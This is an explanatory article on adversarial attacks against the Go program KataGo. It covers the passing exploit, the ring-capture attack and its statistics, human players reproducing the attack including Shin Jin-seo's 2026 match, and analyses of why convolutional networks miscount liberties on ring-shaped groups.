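Many human players would have passed in the victim's position, because people remove dead stones before counting. The adversary's scattered stones would be taken off the board, and the victim would win easily. If the players disagreed about which stones were dead, they could play on to settle it. On this view, the adversary found a quirk in how computers score the game, and the result is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go.

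Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human etiquette. KataGo has optional features for playing on Go servers, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems to be over. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched these features off. Most of their test games also ran through a KataGo command that doesn't support these features.

They add that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training games used many different rule sets, and the network receives the current rules as input, so it had the information it needed to play correctly. The rule set in the tests was at least as common in training as any other. Wu told the team that this rule set made up "a few %" of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in irrelevant ways.

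This answers the complaint that the test was unfair, because KataGo was able to play by the rules used and made a losing move under them. But the other part of the objection still holds. KataGo's assessment that it could capture the scattered stones was probably correct. Its mistake was to stop playing before capturing them. The attack shows that KataGo's policy network can fail badly at deciding when to end a game, but it isn't evidence that KataGo misjudges which groups will live or die.

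### Forbidding the early pass

To find out whether the attack depended on passing, the team added a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The rule also forbids moves inside that territory, because a program that can't pass might otherwise fill in its own liberties until its groups could be captured.

The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play, by about 30 Elo points. Against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

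But the patch can force the victim to play into a seki, a position in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever player moves there first loses stones. This happens when the victim has no other legal move. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the patched program, playing Black, is winning by 8.5 points and should pass, but it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. The team discovered the problem when it trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint. That adversary consistently set up such positions but lost to unpatched KataGo.

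According to FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team patched the victim to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. The patch blocked passing, so an adversary had to win by taking territory or capturing stones. The team then trained an adversary again from random weights with the longer curriculum, which produced the one that captures ring-shaped groups. It beats both the patched and the original versions of KataGo, so its success doesn't depend on the patch. The scoring objection doesn't apply to it either, because the stones it captures are removed from the board.

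### Exploiting KataGo or playing better Go?

A player could also beat KataGo by being better at Go. Anyone with enough computing power could train KataGo for longer, or let it search more deeply, and defeat the current version. Wang and colleagues wouldn't count that as an attack, so they report the adversary's training compute and search visits along with its win rate. Low compute alone doesn't rule out a stronger player, because someone might invent a much more efficient way to train one.

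The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary were simply stronger than KataGo, it should beat the amateurs even more easily than KataGo does.

A team member who is a novice at Go beat both adversaries with each colour. The novice won overwhelmingly against the passing adversary. The second adversary put up more resistance but lost by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also ran the second adversary on the public server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. The KGS results are stronger evidence than the novice's few games because they come from many opponents who had no stake in the research.

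One flaw in these tests is that the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search, so it set traps for KataGo rather than for the people it was playing. An accurate model of each person might have helped it, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the difference would be large, because their adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. The passing adversary at one point won more than 90% of its games against the first checkpoint in its curriculum. By the end of training it won only about 22%, even though it could query that checkpoint's network just as it could any other.

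## How does the cyclic attack win, and why does more search not stop it?

The second adversary beats KataGo by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a ring around other stones. The ring is usually so large that KataGo loses the game once it is captured. Such groups are rare in ordinary play, but the adversary almost always produces one. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that even there KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. The attack needs room and wins only on boards of at least 12×12.

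### One game, stage by stage

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. The victim, the patched version that can't pass early, plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, well into the superhuman range. The adversary plays White with 600 visits and is a slightly earlier version than the one that achieved the best results.

White opens badly. By move 9 Black's estimated chance of winning is over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage in that position.

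At move 20 White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning Black could capture it. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because a program that is already strong in an area is more likely to ignore moves there.

The small group is the bait, and Black surrounds it as it would any invading group. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay explaining the attack, recommends using a group with barely enough room to live and mentions dead stones as an alternative.

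At move 74, White begins using its "dead" stones to help encircle Black's stones in the top left, which by then form a closed ring around the bait. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves, so Black has plenty of time to respond. In other games, KataGo escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups.

Black's last chance to save the ring comes at move 189. One straightforward move would save it and win the game by a huge margin, but Black plays elsewhere. Pelrine thinks the saving move would be trivial for any human who normally plays at KataGo's level, and that someone who had played for only a few months might also find it. The game lasts another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

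### What a beginner would count

A simplified position shows why the danger is easy for people to see. White (○) has an inner group with two eyes, and White's outer stones are connected to a living group beyond the diagram:

```
  ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
  ○ ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○
  ○ ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● a ○
  ○ ● ○ . ○ . ○ ● b ○
  ○ ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● c ○
  ○ ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○
  ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

Black's ring has 20 stones. The only empty points touching it are *a*, *b* and *c*, all on the outside, so it has three liberties. Black can't turn any of them into an eye, because each one also touches White's outer wall. If Black plays on one of them, the ring loses a liberty and gains none. White can therefore capture the ring in three moves whoever plays first, which swings the score by at least 40 points.

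If the bait doesn't have two eyes, it is in a capturing race with the ring, and White wins if the ring runs out of liberties first. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a player who studied the adversary's games noticed that its inner groups use up the ring's liberties. KataGo seemed to treat those groups as dead, although they had enough liberties to survive for a while.

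KataGo rates these rings as very safe, probably because its network miscounts their liberties. A person counts each adjacent empty point once, whatever the shape of the group. KataGo's hand-written inputs give exact counts only up to three liberties, and by the time a ring has that few, it may be too late to escape.

### Win rates and cost

The strongest version of the adversary, always playing with 600 visits, had these results against Latest, the KataGo network that the team attacked:

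| Victim's visits | Passing patch | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

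The intervals are calculated from the numbers of games using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one for proportions. They show which true win rates are reasonably compatible with each result. The last two overlap so much that we can't tell whether going from one million visits to ten million helped KataGo. But the drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

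The result at ten million visits may also slightly overstate the adversary's strength. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Even so, KataGo used more than a hundred times as many visits per move as ELF OpenGo did in its games against professionals, which was 80,000.

Few of the games are close. In the sample games the project published in *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won six against the ten-million-visit victim by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so if the capture fails it has almost nothing left.

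Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, roughly 14% of the computation used to train Latest, and possibly less, because the figure for Latest is a lower bound. The adversary needed about a million games, under 2% of the number used to train Latest. Most of the adversary's computation went into the final stages of training, when the victim was searching most deeply.

The attack would have worked well with less training. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the patched victim playing with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points, although they probably made more difference against victims with more search.

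The attack still took about a hundred times as much compute as the passing attack. In the discussion under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a team member recalled that they had considered cancelling the run but let it continue because some of their chips were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply. If the team had needed the chips for something else, they might have concluded that the patched KataGo was robust. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a program has no such weakness.

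### KataGo's estimate during the game

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the error with the same −log p penalty that KataGo's training uses. In games that the adversary won against a victim with 4,096 visits, the average penalty was unusually high for most of the game and fell close to its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Those last moves mostly come after the capture, when the result is obvious.

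This high estimate is partly defensible. Until move 189 of the game that Pelrine analysed, Black could have won by a large margin, so an estimate of 99% was close to the value under perfect play. But it was a bad prediction of the actual result, because KataGo was going to miss the saving move. After move 189, the estimate was wrong by both standards.

Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. In one game in *Game analysis*, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248. At its next turn, move 250, the estimate was below 1%. It was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and eventually won by 140.5 points.

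These swings happened during a ko fight, which may explain them. Each ko threat and its answer delay the capture by two moves. If KataGo's search could only just reach the capture before such an exchange, it may fall short afterwards, and the estimate then goes back to relying on the network's predictions for positions before the capture. This would be another case of the horizon effect that people suspected in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee.

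The adversary's estimates change much more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident. Its value network was trained on many games in which the trap succeeded and many in which it failed, whereas the trap hardly ever arose in KataGo's self-play.

### What more search improves

The falling win rates suggest that search makes KataGo more robust, but they could have other causes. The adversary models its victim as playing without search, which becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. An earlier version of the adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, won all its games in one set of tests when it fully simulated the victim's search. It won fewer when it ignored that search. A victim that searches more might also form fewer rings, without judging them any better.

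To separate these effects, the team tested KataGo on fixed positions. Its Go expert selected ten games that the earlier adversary had won against a victim with 1,600 visits, and found the victim's last chance to win in each. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000. The expert had picked positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, so these proportions may not hold for others, but they show that more search does improve KataGo's judgment of rings.

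The adversary can respond by making the trap deeper. The team compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins with 25 wins by the final adversary against a victim with ten million visits, counting the moves from the victim's last chance to the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier adversary and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the two kinds of game were alike.

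Six of the wins against the weaker search needed a trap of only three moves, while every win against the stronger search needed at least five. When the team gave KataGo more visits in those six positions, 500,000 were enough to solve five of them. The sixth took between 1 million and 2.5 million.

The same change appears during training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but it used a different method that often didn't involve a ring. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo could usually save the group until the move before the capture, so even a moderate search defeated the attack, and the adversary won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary relied mainly on rings from about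 270 million steps, but it began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near 500 million, when its traps had become deeper.

The team also tested how much search would be enough. They took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against a victim with a million visits, again at the victim's last chance, and let KataGo search each one for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Five positions are too few to show that a billion visits would always fail, and the result is compatible with a true failure rate of only about 50%. But a billion visits is about 100 times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so even that failure rate would rule out search as a practical cure.

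### Why the search reaches the capture so late

KataGo's search has no independent check on its value network until a line of play reaches a position that the network judges correctly. Here, this is usually a position in which White has captured the ring or is about to. Every earlier position contains the ring, and the network rates nearly all of them as wins for Black.

This also leaves the search without guidance on the way there. On White's turns, all moves seem to lose, so filling one of the ring's liberties looks no better than playing anywhere else. On Black's turns, all moves seem to win, so the move that saves the ring doesn't stand out. When moves have the same average value, the selection formula gives them visits in proportion to their policy probabilities. The search then depends on the policy network for the right moves, and that network learned to imitate searches that used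 the same faulty estimates.

As an invented example, suppose that White needs several moves in a row to capture the ring, that the policy network gives each of them a probability of one in 30, and that Black spends its turns on moves that don't affect the ring. The search would need about 900 visits to reach a capture that takes two White moves, 27,000 for three, 810,000 for four and 24 million for five. Multiplying the search by 100 would extend it by only a little more than one White move.

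The search also has to find the capture more than once. After first reaching it, the search will return to that line because it turned out well for White, and the estimate for Black's first move will gradually fall. The search then tries another Black move that still looks like a win, and has to find the same capture again. If Black has 50 harmless-looking moves and only one saves the ring, the search may have to reject many of them before it settles on that one.

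Some informal evidence suggests that KataGo's visits spread out in this way. A contributor to the forum thread gave KataGo 5,000 visits in a position from one of the adversary's games and found that its top move received only 2.7% of them. Another contributor pointed out that KataGo's analysis mode has a setting that widens the search at the first move. But a later post reported that every legal move still received at least 50 of 10,000 visits with the setting off.

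In theory, a search with no limit would examine every continuation and play perfectly whatever its network predicted. A contributor to the same thread expressed a more useful hope, that the network only needs a roughly correct idea of rings and search can fill in the rest. The first efforts to train KataGo against the attack didn't achieve this. According to FAR AI, a retrained adversary beat the defended network of December 2023 in 27% of games at 65,536 visits. *Iterated adversarial training* reports a 42% win rate for an adversary against a network with further defensive training, at the same number of visits.

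### Why more search doesn't help the adversary

The adversary uses very little search. Against a victim with ten million visits, it uses roughly one visit for every 17,000 of KataGo's. In tests of about 150 games per setting against the patched victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. More than 600 didn't help and may have made it weaker.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. The adversary learned during training which positions lead KataGo into the trap, so it doesn't have to work out the whole capture during the game. Its model of KataGo may also limit the value of deeper search, because the further ahead it looks, the more of KataGo's replies it has to predict correctly.

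In four of the ten losses that the team examined, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let the ring escape. In some of these games, its model of KataGo had wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so it delayed the capture.

An experienced Go player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* wrote that the adversary often reaches a winning position, gives it away several times with bad moves, and then wins anyway. The player's explanation was that the KataGo network the adversary trained against seldom punishes these moves, so it never learns that they are bad. People who use the same attack usually close off every escape once they are winning.

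## Can people use the attack, and is the program still superhuman?

The adversary trained only against KataGo, so its traps might have depended on quirks of that program. To test this, Wang and colleagues had it play two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play much as KataGo did, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. It won by capturing rings, as it does against KataGo.

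### Why a 3.5% win rate matters

Both opponents played at full strength. ELF used 80,000 visits per move, as in its games against professionals, and Leela Zero used up to 40,000. Each won most of its games against KataGo, which used 128 visits per move.

The adversary ranked only about 17 kyu on KGS, but its win rate against ELF alone would put it near 3,820 Elo, about level with the best human player at the time. A player who wins 3.5% of games is about 580 Elo points weaker than the opponent, and Wang and colleagues estimate ELF's rating at 4,395 or more. GNU Go, an older program that ranks several grades above the adversary, is about 2,070 points below Lee Sedol. A player 2,000 points weaker than the opponent is expected to win one game in 100,000, so a novice playing ordinary Go should have won none of the 142 games.

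With so few wins, the true win rates are uncertain, plausibly from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF. Even the low end of either range is far higher than a novice would normally achieve.

Leela Zero and ELF may judge rings no better than KataGo does, despite the low rates. The adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted their moves. Their styles of play may also produce fewer rings. A person can adapt to both problems during a game.

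### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and then used it without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo unconnected to the team and the strongest bot available on the server at the time. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as 68%, but no human comes close to that against such a program in ordinary play.

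Pelrine then played handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. He gave the bot three, five and nine stones and won every time. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would almost always beat any opponent, human or machine.

The nine-stone game also shows how much room for error the attack allows. By move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the bot's ring but left many gaps. The bot could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned at move 227 after losing the ring.

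Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, roughly 800 times as many as KataGo needs to surpass the best humans. Wang and colleagues don't report how many attempts these wins took, so we know that a person can beat the programs at that setting but not how reliably. The win over Leela Zero suggests that the program is more vulnerable than the adversary's 6.1% win rate against it implied.

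Unlike the adversary, Pelrine couldn't query his opponents' networks or play them thousands of times. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop a method against an open-source program and then use it against a closed one.

### What "amateur" means here

News reports and discussions often say that an amateur beat KataGo. In Go, an amateur is anyone without professional status, from beginners to players who can sometimes beat professionals. Wang and colleagues call this player, Pelrine, an expert but don't give his rank. They also use "amateur" for the novice on their team who beat the adversary, so that amateur may be far weaker than Pelrine.

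Nobody has shown that a novice can carry out the attack. The player has to build a bait group, keep the surrounding stones alive and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine could do all this after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, so a somewhat weaker player could probably do it in an even game, though how much weaker is unknown.

### Other players and other programs

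Wang and colleagues report that other people have independently used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another open-source program, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. The list omits the players' ranks, the search settings and the number of failed attempts, so it is evidence of how widespread the weakness is but not of how easy it is to exploit.

Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy, a closed Chinese program, to the list of vulnerable programs. Some of the early evidence about Golaxy came from test positions that it misjudged. This is weaker evidence than a won game, because an attacker would still have to steer the program into such a position.

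### Wins over defended networks

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Pelrine then tried to copy newer attacks in games against the December 2023 network, which had trained on such positions for a year. He again studied game records beforehand and played without computer help.

The results were much less one-sided. One attack, which needs an intricate arrangement of stones, took Pelrine more than 20 attempts to win once against KataGo with 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspects that this made KataGo less likely to examine how the move affected the ring. KataGo made the same mistake in that position with 4,096 visits, so the win probably didn't depend on the lower visit count.

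A second attack, which uses a larger ring, was easier. It worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the bait big enough without giving KataGo room to invade it or to connect the ring to its other stones.

He had less success with an attack that induces KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment and doesn't use a ring. It worked when KataGo played without search but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. For the attack to work when KataGo searches, the program has to search the area enough to choose the losing move but not enough to find its consequences. People find it hard to control an opponent's search that precisely.

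Pelrine found it easiest to beat a program that Tseng and colleagues had built around a transformer. The program used 65,536 visits and had won two of three games against professionals.

These attempts show that the extra training made KataGo harder for a person to beat. But a strong player who can keep trying needs only one success to learn what works, and the win on the third attempt suggests that the right variant can still succeed within a few tries.

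### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in Seoul. Shin received a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the handicap was worth 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning before the first move.

The Korean online Go service Tygem ran KataGo on four consumer graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, according to *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」* (羅, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it could examine 26,000 variations in that time. If these are visits, KataGo was searching far more than it needs to for superhuman play, but only about a quarter as much as the older version that Pelrine beat.

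Shin prepared for months. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* (2026), he said that at first he couldn't win any practice games with two stones against a program of similar strength. He put his chances below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he reached the endgame, so he planned to avoid fighting and rely on territory.

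KataGo won the first game in 245 moves. NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到* reports that the coach of the Korean national team, commentating on television, said he had never seen KataGo's second move before. Shin's lead shrank in the middle game. He tried to capture a large white group in the centre, but it escaped, and he resigned.

In the second game, Shin followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error. At move 102 he cut White's large central group in two and went on to win by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points through steady territorial play, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

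Shin played ordinary Go. The match reports describe no bait group or captured ring, and his wins were far closer than the adversary's. He did adapt to KataGo, which he said after the match seems "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. That would be a weakness in a handicap game, where the stronger side starts behind and needs its opponent to make mistakes. But it isn't a blind spot, because KataGo can judge a position correctly and still choose moves that are unlikely to provoke errors.

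Three games are too few to estimate reliably how often Shin would win. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* (2026), he suggested keeping the two stones in a future match but giving KataGo two or three points, which he called a very hard challenge.

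Few other professionals could hold out against KataGo in practice even with three stones, according to 경향신문's *[여적]신공지능* (2026), an editorial in a Korean newspaper. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent the previous decade learning from programs.

Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, while the world's best player needed to receive two stones and still lost a game. The networks and settings differed, so the results aren't exactly comparable. But both men had studied their opponent beforehand, so preparation alone can't explain such a large difference.

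It is unclear whether Shin could have used the ring attack. He said before the match that people could lure AI into mistakes in the AlphaGo era but now have to "meet it with skill". A bonus of 50 million won (about $33,000) for each win gave him a reason to use any easy trick he knew. He didn't use one, but this is only weak evidence that none was available, because he may have thought a trick out of place in a match meant to show what human Go can do.

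### Ke Jie's claim

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said almost the opposite, claiming in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing like a fool (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said that researchers first used a very weak program against a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. They play messy moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses. He said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and described it as exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength.

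His description closely matches the published attack and Pelrine's nine-stone win, so he was probably talking about the same weakness. The report is a user-uploaded item on a news portal and doesn't identify a particular game, network or search setting, so it adds little evidence that the attack still works against the 2026 version of KataGo.

The item also calls the program AlphaGo. Ke lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, and he now says he would certainly have won if he had known about the bug. AlphaGo also learned from self-play, so it may have had the same weakness, but nobody outside DeepMind can check.

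The same item includes Ke's earlier view that the program was too perfect and that he wouldn't be confident even if he received three stones. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is about ordinary Go and the other is about the trick.

### Two meanings of "superhuman"

An essay about the ring attack claimed in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. Its argument is that the aim of Go is to win, and a program that loses 14 of 15 games to an amateur is not better at winning than every human. The program also loses through a mistake that a beginner could see. KataGo also fails a related standard set by Tseng and colleagues, called human robustness, which requires that nobody be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't.

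The opposing view is that "superhuman" describes ordinary games, where KataGo's lead is enormous. Even 김 (2026), in *[김택근의 묵언]신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기*, a newspaper column celebrating Shin's victory, says that beating the program on even terms won't be easy any time soon.

People who take this view can also point out that the adversary discovered the weakness, not Pelrine, and that it took about a million training games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. Any human champion might also have exploitable habits that an attacker could find by playing a million games against an exact copy of the champion.

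But players routinely prepare with computers. If a chess player uses an engine to find a flaw in an opponent's favourite opening and wins by exploiting it, the win still counts. Pelrine also couldn't memorise his games in advance because the bot's moves varied, so he had to apply the general plan he had learned to new positions. And a champion's habits seem unlikely to let a much weaker player win while giving the champion a nine-stone handicap.

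A better objection is that the bot on KGS, unlike a human champion, couldn't learn between games. KataGo's developers have in effect given it a chance to learn by training it on the attack. Pelrine still beat the retrained network, though he needed more attempts.

The two sides mostly agree about the games but disagree about which opponents should count. Ratings don't settle this, because they depend on who is playing. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and one in 15 against people who use the attack. If 1% of its opponents use it, KataGo wins about 99% of its games. If half of them do, the same program wins about 53%.

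## Why does the network misjudge ring-shaped groups?

Programs that different teams built independently make the same mistake about rings. David Wu, KataGo's author, set up test positions by hand for ELF, Leela Zero and MiniGo, all independent copies of AlphaZero, and found that they misjudged rings as badly as KataGo does. The programs all used convolutional networks and learned from self-play, and their training games probably included very few large rings. Any of these shared features could cause the mistake, alone or in combination.

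### Counting the same liberties again

Wu's explanation starts with how information moves across the board in a convolutional network. In each layer, a point receives information only from the 3×3 patch around it, so information about a liberty ten points away takes ten layers to arrive. KataGo's network also uses global pooling, which gives every point summary figures for the whole board, but these don't show which stones belong to the same group.

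Under this constraint, a simple way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. Suppose a stone receives a total of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a total of four to its western neighbour, while another total travels from west to east. This works on any group without a loop, because the count for each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

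On a ring, the network passes the total all the way round, back to liberties the total already includes, and counts them again. To prevent this, the network would have to track where each part of the total came from. Wu expects such tracking to take more capacity and be harder to learn.

He compares two definitions of a group's liberties. The first is the set of all empty points next to the group. The second is a sum in which each stone adds the number of its own empty neighbours to the sums from adjacent stones, without returning to the stone the count came from, with a deduction when the group touches the same empty point from several sides. The set is mathematically neater, but the sum needs less memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a maze and forget to record where it has already been, so the code fails if the maze contains a loop.

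An earlier post by Wu (username lightvector) in *Ars Technica article about go* applies the idea to eyes as well. This may matter because KataGo often stays confident until a move before the ring's capture, when its inputs already give the exact liberty count. A wrong count of eyes could explain such a late error more easily than a wrong count of liberties. If the network counts a ring's only eye from both directions, it would evaluate the ring as a living group with two eyes.

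### A toy example

The following example is invented and far simpler than KataGo's network. Take 12 stones in a line and number them 1 to 12. Stones 2, 6 and 11 have one liberty each and the others have none, so the group has three. In each round, every stone sends its right-hand neighbour its own liberties plus whatever arrived from the left in the previous round:

rᵢ(t+1) = Lᵢ + rᵢ₋₁(t)

Here Lᵢ is the number of liberties next to stone i, and rᵢ(t) is the total it sends to the right in round t. All totals start at zero. A second set of totals travels to the left by the same rule. Each stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the latest totals from its left and right.

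Now join stone 12 to stone 1 to close the ring, and leave the liberties as they are. These are the estimates at stone 1:

| Rounds | Open chain | Closed ring | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 36 | 3 | 18 | 3 |

On the chain, the liberty count reaches the correct number and stays there, because nothing arrives from beyond the ends. On the ring, each direction adds another three liberties to the count every 12 rounds. A single circuit doubles the count, because by then the same three liberties have arrived from both sides.

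An error of this size can make the network misjudge who wins a capturing race. If the group inside the ring has five liberties, a ring with three loses whoever moves first, but a ring with six would win.

A real network wouldn't count to 18. It learns each layer separately, so later layers needn't repeat what earlier ones do, and it could learn to ignore totals above a certain size. KataGo's inputs would also give the correct count for a group with only three liberties. The example shows only that a rule that is exactly right on every open chain can be badly wrong when the chain closes into a ring.

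### Why training might leave the error in place

Small rings don't cause this problem. The ring of stones around a one-point eye fits within the reach of a few layers and appears in nearly every game, and the network has to recognise it to count eyes.

But Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world.

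Even in those games, the wrong rule often gives the right answer, because a ring can live with eyes that would be false in an ordinary group. An eye in an ordinary group is false if the stones around it connect only through the eye itself, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill it in. On a ring, the same stones may also connect around the ring, which makes the eye real. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

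The error therefore adds little to the training penalty. If the network gave the eventual winner a 1% chance, a penalty of 4.6, throughout one game in 1,000, its average penalty would rise by less than 0.005. Training would favor a more complicated counting rule only to the extent that the rule removed this small increase.

Wu is more than 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right, though he says he has no direct evidence that the network adds up liberties in this way. He says the details may be wrong, but he expects the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data to be the main reason for the error.

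### Breaking the ring

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring with a crosscut, a pattern in which two black stones and two white stones sit on opposite diagonals of a small square. Neither pair connects, so the ring is open but the group inside still can't get out. KataGo then judged the positions correctly, whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group.

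A commenter objected that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems involving liberties inside a group, so the miscounting couldn't fully explain the failure. Wu replied that this supports his account, because KataGo handles inner liberties well when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. He concluded that the ring must cause the failure.

The edits show that a closed ring triggers the error, but not how the network processes the ring. A network that had learned to treat any large enclosing group as safe might fail in the same positions.

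Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, although a strict version of the counting rule would stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats stones as connected when they could easily be joined, which would usually be a good assumption. They also observed that the adversary's earlier method often captured groups that weren't rings, which shows that KataGo's network also misjudges liberties in some open groups.

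### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer they studied has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

Researchers compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without. To break the ring, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one point. They chose changes that left the liberty counts, the best move and the life or death of every group unchanged, and that altered the score by at most one point. A sound evaluator should therefore have given both positions in a pair almost the same value, but many versions of KataGo gave them very different values.

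Two or three channels at layer 26 of about 40 differed strongly between the two positions, often across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The pattern appeared in a position the team constructed, in one from a team member's game against KataGo, and more faintly in one where the ring was safe. As a check, the team also changed a stone in a position where the ring was already open, and the same channels showed nothing unusual.

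The team next gave a single ring position to two versions of KataGo, from before and after the developers added ring positions to its training. The same channels differed between the versions, and training on rings had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

This is good evidence that the channels are involved in the error, but they may only reflect its result. Once the network has wrongly classified a ring as safe, later layers will use that classification to compute who owns the territory and who is winning. A channel that represents the winner would also change across the whole board. The position with the safe ring is some evidence against this explanation, because the same player was winning in both versions, but the network's confidence may still have differed.

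The comparison between versions of KataGo also suggests that the error begins before layer 26. Training on rings had little effect on roughly the first 11 layers, but the differences then grew gradually and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the channels at layer 26 "may not be the root cause".

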